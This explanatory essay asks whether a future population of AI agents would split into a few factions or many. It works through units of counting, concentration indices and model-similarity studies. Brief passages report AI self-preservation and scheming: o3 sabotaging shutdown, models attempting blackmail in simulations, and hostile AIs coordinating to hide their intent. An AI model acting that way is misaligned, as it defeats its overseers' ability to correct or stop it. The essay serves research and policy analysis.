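# Will the AI population be a few dominant factions or a long tail?

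## The question and why the answer matters

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other software. One agent may repair a company's code while another answers its customers. Researchers in AI safety ask how many sides a large population of these agents would have if their goals came into conflict, and how much power each side would hold. A faction is a set of agents whose goals are close enough that they would take the same side.

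A million agents running at the same moment could be a single faction, if they are all copies of one model with one aim, or as many as a million factions, if each serves a different owner and puts that owner's interests first. Counting agents is therefore not enough to count factions. Real populations can also fall in between. If thousands of owners use agents that share a model, counting the factions requires finding out whether the model or the owner decides which side an agent would take.

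Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, give a reason to care how many AIs survive a struggle for power. Suppose that each new powerful, power-seeking AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one such AI defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of them survives, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. The philosophers tentatively think people would fare better in that case, although wars between AIs could also kill bystanders. But the population is likely to be about a tenth friendly only if the AIs' values are independent of one another. If copies of one model share its values, a million copies could all turn out friendly or all turn out hostile. Anyone who hopes that some AIs will keep the others in check therefore needs to know whether the AIs' values vary independently or are copied from one model.

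### Models, copies and chips

Most agents consist of a model and some ordinary software around it. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it responds to its input. The weights are stored in files, so copying them costs very little compared with training, and every copy is identical. An instance is one running copy, with its own instructions and memory. Two instances of the same model can therefore do very different work. For example, one may have a bank's instructions and a record of its accounts, while another has a student's half-finished essay.

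A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further on new data. Its weights differ from the original's, sometimes only slightly, and its goals may or may not differ too. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its weights are free to download, run and alter. For other models, the developer (the company or group that trained the model) keeps the weights and decides who may adapt them.

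Inference means running a trained model. Training and inference both use compute, the capacity of AI chips to do calculations. A developer trains a model for a limited time, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and every additional agent needs more compute.

The number of agents that a stock of chips can run changes from year to year. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Li found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A unit of compute could therefore carry nearly 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of the year as at the start. A share of chips is a different measurement from a share of running agents and cannot simply be substituted for it.

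### Singletons and multipolar worlds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case of concentrated power a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine so strong that nobody could thwart its plans.

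A singleton can contain many independent minds. Bostrom (1998) made this point in a November 1998 email, writing that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind". The 2005 paper allows for an enormous variety of agents within a singleton, each with its own goals, as in a liberal democracy. It also describes ways a singleton could form without conquest. All sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept the same basic values, and Bostrom would then count them, together with those values, as one agency. Or a moral code might spread because its followers favor one another, which gives everyone else a reason to join.

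Copies of one AI model may start with the common values that Bostrom's cultures reach only after a long convergence, and they would need no treaty or leader to act as one. Agents with thousands of different goals may instead all live under one authority that none of them can challenge. Someone counting goals would then find great variety, even though there would be only one independent power.

Bostrom considered it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He cites a historical trend, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and nation states to international bodies, and the chance that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology gives one agency a decisive lead. The trend took thousands of years, so it is little help in predicting the next ten. Bostrom also says that cryptography could work against some singletons by making central control harder.

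Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), this time discussing the alternative. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to part of the book's eleventh chapter, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. Such a scenario may arise by itself, or people may bring it about deliberately for safety. It is harder to predict than one with a singleton, because the forecaster has to know how the agents interact as well as what each of them is like. The book gives multipolar scenarios little space, but the guide warns against taking this as a sign that most researchers expect a singleton. It points to the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the most vocal proponent of the opposite view.

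*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) works out one multipolar world in detail. Its inhabitants are "ems", software emulations of scanned human brains. An employer can train an em for a job and copy it a million times. All the copies of one original human form a clan, and most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. Ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins, so clans act as units in finance, politics and labour negotiations. Shifting coalitions of clans may dominate em city politics. The vast em population would therefore have about a thousand major clans, and fewer political sides when those clans form coalitions.

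This is a useful precedent for a population of AI copies, but Hanson's clans hold together for human reasons. A reviewer at Econlib (2016) complained that the whole analysis tacitly assumes ems are "just as human as you or me". AI models are not emulations of particular people, so human family feeling is not evidence that one instance of a model would side with another.

The word "multipolar" is also too broad for an estimate, since it covers a standoff among four AIs as well as a market with four billion. In the standoff an analyst can study each player's best reply to the others, using game theory. In the market hardly any single player matters, and the analyst needs the tools that economists and evolutionary biologists use for large populations. It is therefore better to distinguish three kinds of population:

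- unipolar, where power lies with one faction;
- oligopolistic, where it lies with a handful;
- diffuse, where it lies with very many.

There is no sharp border between a handful and very many. A population can move from one kind to another, depending partly on how far ahead the leading AI is and how quickly AI systems can improve themselves.

### Why a head count misleads

Counts of AI agents attract press coverage. According to TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026), China had 4.95 million active agents in 2026 and could have 197 million by 2030, an increase of about forty-fold. In early 2026, 1.5 million agents were reportedly registered on a single social network for AI agents, Moltbook, equal to almost a third of China's 2026 total.

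Moltbook's database showed that the figure was misleading. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, counts only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop of code. People could also post while posing as agents, and Wiz's Gal Nagli, quoted in Fortune (2026), wrote that the platform could not tell an AI from "just a human with a script". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the result as heavy centralization behind a large headline number. The number of owners is not a count of factions either, because the owners may have relied on the same few models, and many of them may have wanted similar things.

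Even an honest count depends on the choice of model. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents near-future chips could run. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027, a scarce component that limits chip production, to calculate how many top-end Nvidia chips or equivalents manufacturers could make. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip can run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent.

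With today's most capable models, the hardware could run roughly 33 to 167 million agents. Working nonstop, they would put in as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees working forty hours each. With the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 57 times as many. These figures describe what the hardware could support, and Li and Bye note that delays in building data centres could push the date back.

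Cheap copying also lets people buy more voters. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* lists three common beliefs: everyone should have a vote, almost everyone should be free to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election. It is hard to keep all three once a digital mind can spend money to reproduce quickly. Hanson finds the same problem and concludes that "one em one vote works badly". Weighting votes by speed seems feasible to him, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Because the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, voting by speed is close to voting by compute.

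### Three ways to weigh a faction

Compute is thus one natural weight for a faction, since it limits how many agents the faction can run and how much thinking they can do. Money is another, because a faction can spend it on chips, human labour, goods or political influence. The third is access, which means what an agent is permitted or able to do in important institutions and systems, regardless of its compute or money. An agent that approves payments for a government ministry has a lot of access but may need only a small fraction of a chip's compute.

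The three need to be measured separately because they don't always rise and fall together. Compute can grow faster than money, for example, when chips are installed before there are enough customers to pay for their use. Li and Bye calculate that if 20 percent of the coming compute served paying customers at current prices, it would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenues have been growing about fivefold annually, and at that pace they would reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If that trend continues, the agents on the new chips will have a large share of the world's compute but far less money than the amount of hardware suggests. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 20 percent is an assumption, though Li and Bye call it conservative.

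Money can also go to someone other than whoever does the work. *Superintelligence* describes a multipolar economy with cheap substitutes for human workers, little regulation and strong property rights. As *Superintelligence 17* summarises it, human wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, and capital earns all of the income. The humans who own capital become very wealthy. An AI worker there might run on a chip day and night and own nothing, while its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, collects the proceeds. Whether to credit that money to the worker's faction depends on who really controls it.

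Access to other people's machines can be far out of proportion to compute or revenue. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which an open-weight model built working attacks on six versions of a web browser for about $1,000 each. The browser has more than 200 million users. Almost any small group could afford that sum, and it would hardly register in statistics of compute or revenue. A working attack is still some way from lasting control of those machines, so the test is evidence that entry can be cheap, but it does not measure how much power an attacker could keep.

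To estimate the number of factions, researchers must first choose what to count, such as models, developers or principals. They must then test whether agents in different groups have different goals, since groups that would take the same side count as one faction. Next, they measure each group's share of compute, money and access, and project those shares into the coming years. Safety planners can use the projection when deciding whether to prepare for one dominant AI, a handful or a great many.

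## Choosing what to count and how to measure concentration

The same group of AI agents can yield very different counts, depending on the unit. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case set in 2030. Someone lets a Claude agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7, and sends a cluster of small Qwen agents to examine nearby routers. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them, and the Qwen agents consult MeshBoost, a mapping service with AIs of its own. Three months later, when the Qwen agents no longer exist, the FBI arrives because some agent in the chain used a defense contractor's network without permission.

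An investigator counting by instance could find eighteen instances of Claude and an unknown number of others. Counting by model gives only a handful, and Alexa might not be separate from Claude, because it runs on a custom build of Claude. Counting by developer separates the two again, because Alexa belongs to Amazon. Counting by principal leaves perhaps two parties, the householder and whoever operates MeshBoost.

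### Seven units, from instance to country

The instance is the finest unit, and it is the right one if each copy cares about its own success and is indifferent to that of the other copies. Philosophers call such goals indexical. A climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro, for example, is not satisfied when a friend gets there. If the copies all want the same outcome, no matter who brings it about, counting them only measures how much work one faction can do. Instances are also hard to track, because some last no longer than a single task and one conversation may move between data centres on several continents.

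An agent with its own instructions and memory can outlast any single instance. Counting such agents works well when they are long-running and their experiences have changed what they pursue, but it is misleading when their instructions merely assign tasks. Arbel and colleagues imagine two instances of Claude, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. They might compete for the same travel budget, but if someone swapped their instructions, each would presumably book the other's flight. Agents are goal-distinct only if they would still pursue different outcomes when given the same situation and the same information.

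Fine-tuning can change a model's goals directly, so a fine-tune should be counted separately when it has trained a model away from its original behaviour. Volunteers have done this to one of OpenAI's open-weight models, removing most of its guardrails. But fine-tuning may also teach a model only a document format or a specialist vocabulary, and a company's fifty versions of this kind should not be counted as fifty factions. Lists of published fine-tunes also include versions that nobody runs.

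Counting by model assumes that the weights determine which side an agent would take, which is reasonable if goals come mainly from training. When a new version has the same goals as the old one, though, this method wrongly counts it as a new faction. It also works badly for products that combine several models, because no single set of weights determines what the product does.

Grouping models by developer removes the problem of versions. A developer can train all its models toward the same goals, and it can change or withdraw any model whose weights it keeps. It cannot recall weights it has released, so agents running on an open-weight model may be outside its control. Training can also fail, in which case models from rival developers might share a goal that neither developer intended and end up on the same side. We can only find out by experiment whether different models share goals.

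The principal is the right unit to count if agents do as they are told. An agent that faithfully serves a bank is on the bank's side, even if the bank switches to another supplier's model. But a principal only partly influences an agent's goals. Arbel and colleagues list six influences: the pretraining data, the training meant to instil values, the training on tasks with checkable answers, the system prompt, the user's request and the environment. A typical user controls only the request. In simulations that deliberately set up conflicting goals, leading models sometimes attempted blackmail that no principal had asked for. Many principals may also want the same things, as with the human owners on Moltbook.

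Counting by country is useful if governments could take control of the developers and data centres on their territory, as they might in a war. In peacetime, it groups together companies that compete with each other. It can also put a model and its user in different groups, as when an American household runs Qwen, a Chinese model.

Each instance belongs to a model and each model to a developer, but principals don't fit into this hierarchy. One bank may use models from three developers, each of which also serves the bank's competitors. It therefore helps to make the estimate at least twice, once assuming that an agent's weights determine which side it takes and once assuming that its principal does. Suppose that 1,000 companies of equal size use AI agents, and that one model does 60 percent of the work and another does 40 percent. There are at most two factions under the first assumption and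 up to 1,000 under the second.

### Thin and thick identity

The law professors Arbel and Salib and the philosopher Goldstein ask how courts and regulators can work out which AI caused a harm. They divide the problem into "thin" and "thick" identification. Thin identification ties every action of an AI to a human principal, much as banks must know which customer is behind a transaction. Thick identification sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals.

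One argument is that the law will need to penalize both AI agents and their owners. Even a careful owner may be unable to foresee or supervise everything an agent does, so penalties for owners will not prevent every harm. An agent that pursues goals will tend to avoid actions that would take away its means of achieving them, so penalties for the AI might help, provided they fall on the right agent.

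Two people can count as one agent or two, depending on their goals. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and hand her own property over to Betty to keep it from being seized. The law must then treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

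Thin identification would give the number of principals. Thick identification comes closer to the number of factions, but several agents with separate goals might still take the same side in a conflict and so form one faction.

Arbel and colleagues use a behavioural test for thick identity. A collection of AIs counts as one agent if it acts as though it were rationally pursuing a coherent set of goals, even if it isn't conscious. The idea resembles John Locke's account of persons, in which mental states belong to the same thinker if they interact in the right way.

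The article lists six reasons the test is hard to apply. In a swarm, it is difficult to tell where one bundle of beliefs and desires ends and the next begins. Models from different companies can work together so closely that the boundaries between them may not matter. An agent may receive new weights, new instructions and new memories one after another until, like the ship of Theseus, it has nothing of the original left. Many instances appear and vanish within a single job. If two copies each inherit part of an agent's memory, neither is obviously the original. Observers also have to infer goals from behaviour, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

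There is a little evidence on how models regard their copies. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they were told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to copies. The evidence is weak because this warning also made shutdown sound more final, and a model might react to that without having any attitude to its copies.

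### Whether property would sort AIs by goal

Arbel and colleagues propose avoiding these obstacles with a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Whoever holds its secret digital key could act in its name and issue limited permissions to other AIs, for example to inspect a network but not change it, or to spend up to $100. A public registry would let a bank or supplier check each permission within milliseconds.

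Thin identification follows directly, because every A-corp would have a registered human owner. The argument for thick identification is that A-corps without coherent goals would not survive. AIs need resources to achieve any goal, and compute to run at all, and they would hold those resources through A-corps. The law would treat any action taken with the key as the A-corp's own, so an AI manager that gave full control to an AI with different goals could lose everything and have no legal remedy. Managers would therefore share broad powers only with AIs whose goals they trusted, and give the rest narrow permissions. Some would misjudge, and their A-corps would waste their assets in internal struggles, run out of compute and disappear. The surviving A-corps would each behave like a single agent with coherent goals, without anyone having had to look inside a model to find out what those goals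 were.

This is a plausible account of how control within a company might come to follow goals, but it is less convincing as a way to count factions.

The sorting depends on a legal system that does not exist. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to fall short, since some AIs would lie about their identity and some of their business partners would prefer not to check. They want the law to require registration. Even then, humans would own the assets. In a footnote, they concede that an owner who dislikes an AI's private goals might take all the A-corp's money as dividends and close it down. Where owners keep such tight control, the A-corp's wealth should be counted as the owner's.

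Goals could also remain mixed inside an A-corp. Managers might hire AIs that do not share their aims and pay them by letting them use some of the company's resources for their own projects. This would matter little if the hired AIs received a small share. But according to the article, a large, united group of lower-level agents might also end up setting the company's goals.

A more serious weakness of selection is that it removes only A-corps whose members waste resources by working against one another. An AI that cooperates in ordinary business but would change sides in a major conflict wastes nothing until the conflict comes, so bankruptcy would not remove it beforehand. Yet its choice in a conflict determines its faction. Arbel and colleagues discuss such sudden betrayals and reply that the law could seize a rogue A-corp's assets and that other A-corps would help to stop it. That is a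 reason to expect some protection against betrayal, but not a way to tell who would betray whom.

Finally, the argument allows two A-corps to have the same goals. The article expects registration and capital costs to discourage a separate A-corp for every instance. But if each household had one for its personal assistant, and the same model ran them all, millions of A-corps could form a single faction. The article mentions the danger of a "monoculture of AI goals" and suggests that voters could require developers to train their models in more varied ways. Because A-corps can share goals, the registry would give an upper limit on the number of factions among registered AIs, provided every A-corp were united internally. It would also be a valuable record of who controls how much money.

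### Why a count of digital minds is not a count of factions

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, forecasts how many AI systems will have traits that make them look like candidates for moral concern. The traits are consistent goals, a stable personality, general intelligence, and the abilities to act in a complex environment and to learn and grow. A system needs several of them but not all. Shiller counts the roles that AIs play for their users, so one model on one cluster of chips that holds conversations as a hundred virtual friends counts as a hundred digital minds.

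The first of Shiller's two methods starts from demand. Shiller lists possible uses, including virtual friends, researchers, robot assistants, military drones and game characters, and estimates for each when a workable product will appear and how many people will adopt it. The median estimates add up to 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. These figures are very uncertain. The high estimates add up to 2.3 billion for 2030, almost 500 times the median total.

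The second method starts from supply:

number of minds = total compute × fraction used for digital minds ÷ compute per mind

In Shiller's moderate scenario for 2030, the world's AI chips can perform about 6.2 × 10²³ operations a second, and one ten-thousandth of that capacity runs digital minds. Each mind needs 1.4 × 10¹² operations a second, enough for the small open-weight model Llama-2 7B to process 100 tokens a second. This gives 44 million minds in 2030 and, by the same method, 532 million in 2035. These counts depend heavily on the compute per mind, which is a guess. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, the 2030 figure falls to about 62,000.

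Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, even without extreme assumptions. Both of these central estimates are well below that for 2030, but both exceed 250 million by 2035.

The 44 million lies within the range that Li and Bye gave for today's most capable models, but the agreement means little because Li and Bye assigned all the chips in their forecast to agents, while Shiller assigns a tiny fraction of compute to much smaller models. Two populations with similar head counts can therefore use very different amounts of compute.

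The amount of work per mind varies too. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week and that a virtual researcher gets through ten subjective years per calendar year. One researcher would think for as many hours as about 280 friends. Some powerful agents might not appear in the count, because software can write code or do research without much of a personality.

The count also doesn't measure whether goals differ. Shiller deliberately requires only that a digital mind appear to have consistent goals, which is reasonable for predicting how people will react to AIs. But the same model can play both a hero and a villain in a video game, who appear to have opposite goals. They would count as two digital minds, though they might be one faction. Shiller also points out that virtual friends could give their makers considerable influence over society. If one company supplied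 100 million of them, its influence might matter more than how many separate personalities they had.

### Measuring concentration

Once an analyst has chosen a unit and estimated each group's share of compute, money or access, they can use a few simple formulas to measure how concentrated the shares are. Let s₁ be the largest group's percentage share, s₂ the second largest, and so on down to sₙ, with the shares adding up to 100.

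- Top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ
- Tail share = 100 − top-k share
- Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²
- Effective number = 10,000 ÷ HHI

The top-k share is the easiest measure to understand. The top-four share, for instance, is the combined share of the four largest groups, and the tail share is the rest. But a top-four share of 80 percent could mean four groups with 20 percent each, or one group with 77 percent and three with 1 percent each.

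The HHI distinguishes these cases because squaring gives large shares extra weight. An older edition of the US merger guidelines, in the section *1.5 Concentration and Market Shares*, gives this as one reason to prefer it to the top-four share. The other is that the HHI also takes account of the groups outside the top four. The index is 10,000 when one group has everything and approaches zero when there are many small groups of similar size. Divided by 10,000, it is the probability that two randomly chosen units, such as two AI chips, belong to the same group. The US Department of Justice gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which have an HHI of 2,600, or a probability of 26 percent.

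The effective number is how many equal-sized groups would have the same HHI. For the department's four firms, it is 3.8, slightly less than four because their shares are unequal.

US competition authorities use the HHI to judge mergers. The 2023 guidelines from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the department describes one between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. These thresholds remained in use after the change of administration in 2025. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced early that year that the guidelines were still in effect, according to Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC*, and the Justice Department's HHI page still cited them in July 2026.

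A "highly concentrated" market has an HHI above 1,800, or an effective number of fewer than about 5.6 equal competitors. This cut-off is a convention that has changed over time. Before 2010, the merger guidelines also used 1,800. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the 2010 guidelines presumed a merger illegal only if it took the HHI above 2,500, equivalent to four equal firms, and the 2023 guidelines lowered that level to 1,800. The thresholds are meant for markets in which firms might raise prices or stop competing. No one has shown that a population of AIs becomes safer or more dangerous at the same values.

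In an invented example, four factions hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the world's AI compute. The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, and the effective number is 3.3. Then 1,000 independent agents arrive, each its own faction, and together they take 1 percent of the compute. The original four shrink to 39.6, 29.7, 19.8 and 9.9 percent. Each newcomer has 0.001 percent, so their squares add only a thousandth of a point to the HHI. The HHI falls to 2,940 and the effective number rises to 3.4. The number of factions has gone from 4 to 1,004, but the distribution of power has hardly changed.

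Two populations can also have the same effective number but differ in ways that matter to safety planners. The last two populations in the table both have an effective number of 4.0. One contains four equal factions, any three of which could combine against the fourth. In the other, a single faction has half of all the compute, and the remaining 1,000 tiny factions would all have to unite to match it. An estimate should therefore give the largest share and the tail share along with the effective number.

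| Invented population | Factions | Largest share | Tail beyond top four | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20 and 10% | 4 | 40% | 0% | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| The same four, plus 1,000 sharing 1% | 1,004 | 39.6% | 1% | 2,940 | 3.4 |
| The same four, plus 1,000 sharing 50% | 1,004 | 20% | 50% | 753 | 13.3 |
| Four equal factions | 4 | 25% | 0% | 2,500 | 4.0 |
| One with 50%, plus 1,000 sharing 50% | 1,001 | 50% | 49.9% | 2,503 | 4.0 |

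Treating two factions with shares a and b as one raises the HHI by 2ab, so mistakes about whether factions share goals matter most when the factions are large. If the factions with 30 and 20 percent turn out to have the same goals, the index rises by 1,200 points, to 4,200, and the effective number drops from 3.3 to 2.4. If the 1,000 agents that share 1 percent turn out to be a single faction, the index rises by less than one point. Researchers with limited time should therefore compare the goals of the largest groups first. Another version of the effective number counts groups with similar goals as partly the same, but it requires measuring how similar those goals are.

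### Two common errors

A common error is to mix units. Suppose that the four factions in the example are developers, and that the largest serves 1,000 companies of equal size. An analyst who lists those companies separately, but leaves the other three developers whole, replaces one share of 40 percent with 1,000 shares of 0.04 percent. The largest developer's contribution to the HHI drops from 1,600 points to 1.6, and the effective number rises from 3.3 to 7.1, although control of the chips hasn't changed. The analyst should count either developers or principals throughout, and credit each with the resources it would command in a conflict. The same chip may have an owner, a developer that rents it and a customer whose agent runs on it. If the analyst credits the chip to all three, the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

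The other error is to assume that a tail with many factions also has a lot of power. In the population where 1,000 agents share 1 percent of the compute, they make up 99.6 percent of the factions, so a chart of head counts would show almost nothing else. A tail's total share shows whether it has real weight, as it does where the 1,000 agents hold half of the compute. This share has to be calculated again for money and for access. The browser attacks, which needed few resources, suggest that a tail with negligible compute could still have substantial access.

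## Testing whether agents' goals really differ

There are theoretical reasons to think that models from different developers might take the same side in a conflict. Since 2025, researchers have also compared models' answers, mistakes, stated preferences and treatment of one another.

### The argument that AIs will be alike

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued that advanced AIs will probably be alike in their alignment, meaning how far they pursue what people intended. His reasons were mostly economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its developer can afford to run many copies and would rather fine-tune it for a new job than train another. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to license the system than to build a rival. A government or company that insisted on building its own would probably copy the method that had already worked,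 because a failed training run is expensive. Developers would use the first systems to help build the next ones, which would tend to inherit their alignment. More reckless groups might eventually train something as powerful as the first system, but Hubinger expected the leading systems to be far ahead by then.

If Hubinger is right, aligned and misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist at the same time, so people could not count on friendly AIs to defeat hostile ones. AIs with the same weights, or the same kind of training, should also find it easy to coordinate. Hostile AIs could wait and act together, so people might not get the warning that a single AI would give by rebelling too early. This could happen without a monopoly, since Hubinger thought it quite plausible that many organisations would run AIs that were all alike in alignment.

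Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people need to specify how AIs are alike. He expected them to have similar algorithms but very different fine-tuning data, and he thought alignment depended heavily on the fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning only directs it to a task it can already do and doesn't change its underlying aims. Shah did expect most AIs to end up similarly aligned, but he thought this would happen because people would work to align them.

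Shah also doubted that similar AIs would cooperate easily. Humans are built very much alike, and they still fail to bargain and coordinate. Even identical AIs could fight if their goals were indexical, such as each wanting resources for itself. Hubinger agreed that AIs serving different people would take on some of those people's self-regarding goals, but he thought bargaining among such AIs would be less dangerous than bargaining with a misaligned one.

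Even if all AIs are equally aligned, they may form many factions or only one. There may be as many factions as principals if every AI faithfully serves its own principal, but just one if every AI is misaligned in the same way.

Experiments can measure whether models give similar answers, have similar values, or are willing to act together. These are easy to confuse. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes while pursuing opposing goals, and models with the same values may still compete if each wants the same resource for itself.

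### Similar answers and shared mistakes

Models from different developers often give similar answers even to questions that have no correct one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They compared numerical representations of the responses' meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

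But two responses to the same request will resemble each other because they share a subject and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. The typical pair had a similarity score of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, the level the earlier study treated as a sign of convergence. The earlier study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't explain all of their similarity.

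The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues found two clusters of responses, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5 percent of the responses compared time to a river. Other responses compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt produced more varied answers. A model's usual answer is therefore a poor guide to what it might do under different instructions.

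Shared mistakes are better evidence that two models are alike than shared correct answers, since any two good models will agree on what is correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even independent models would agree more often than random guessing predicts. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

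A model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Matches this close could help an analyst find products that run on the same weights under different names.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

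similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version of the similarity measure, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is 90 percent accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of questions. If they actually agree on 91 percent, halfway between 82 and 100, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence. Among 130 models, those from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable.

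Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the answers may have leaked into the training data.

Overlapping training data could explain much of this, and could lead many AIs into the same accident without giving them a common goal. Two models with opposite goals for an election might both predict the wrong winner. Shared mistakes can also look like favouritism. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Loyalty isn't needed to explain this, because a judge that gets a question wrong will also mark the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it, as Kim and colleagues point out.

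### Similar values

To study values more directly, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, in case the order affected the choice. They then calculated a score, or utility, for every outcome so that the scores matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

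probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility across choices, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. If x and y have the same average utility, the model chooses each half the time.

The scores would mean little if the choices were inconsistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled trios of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models picked the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

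Mazeika and colleagues then compared the models' lists of utilities. More capable models had more similar lists, and this held across model families. The researchers suspect overlapping training data is the cause.

This is better evidence about goals than similar metaphors are, but it still depends on models' answers about imaginary outcomes. A model with tools and a job to do might act differently. The wording can also hide conflicts. "You receive a pet parrot" describes a different outcome for each model that reads it, so two models might give it the same high score but compete if there were only one parrot. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If another model put itself first in the same way, the comparison would show agreement even though their goals could conflict. Researchers could avoid this problem by naming the agent that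 benefits in each outcome.

Further training can change these values. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the utilities of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to scenarios outside the training data. That supports Shah's view that fine-tuning matters, although a developer that used the same target for every model would make them more alike.

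### Whether models take one another's side

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested how five models from five developers treat other agents in seven work settings. In one, a model has just enough server capacity to finish its own jobs when a second agent arrives and needs some. In another, a model manages an agent that receives abusive comments. The researchers, who work with Anthropic, measured how often each model comforted, protected or gave something up for the other agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so 38 percent of the time, and the other models 27 to 32 percent.

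Claude and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro treated members of their own model families better than outsiders, while xAI's Grok 4.3 treated other Groks worse. These differences were modest, averaging at most 13 percentage points across the settings.

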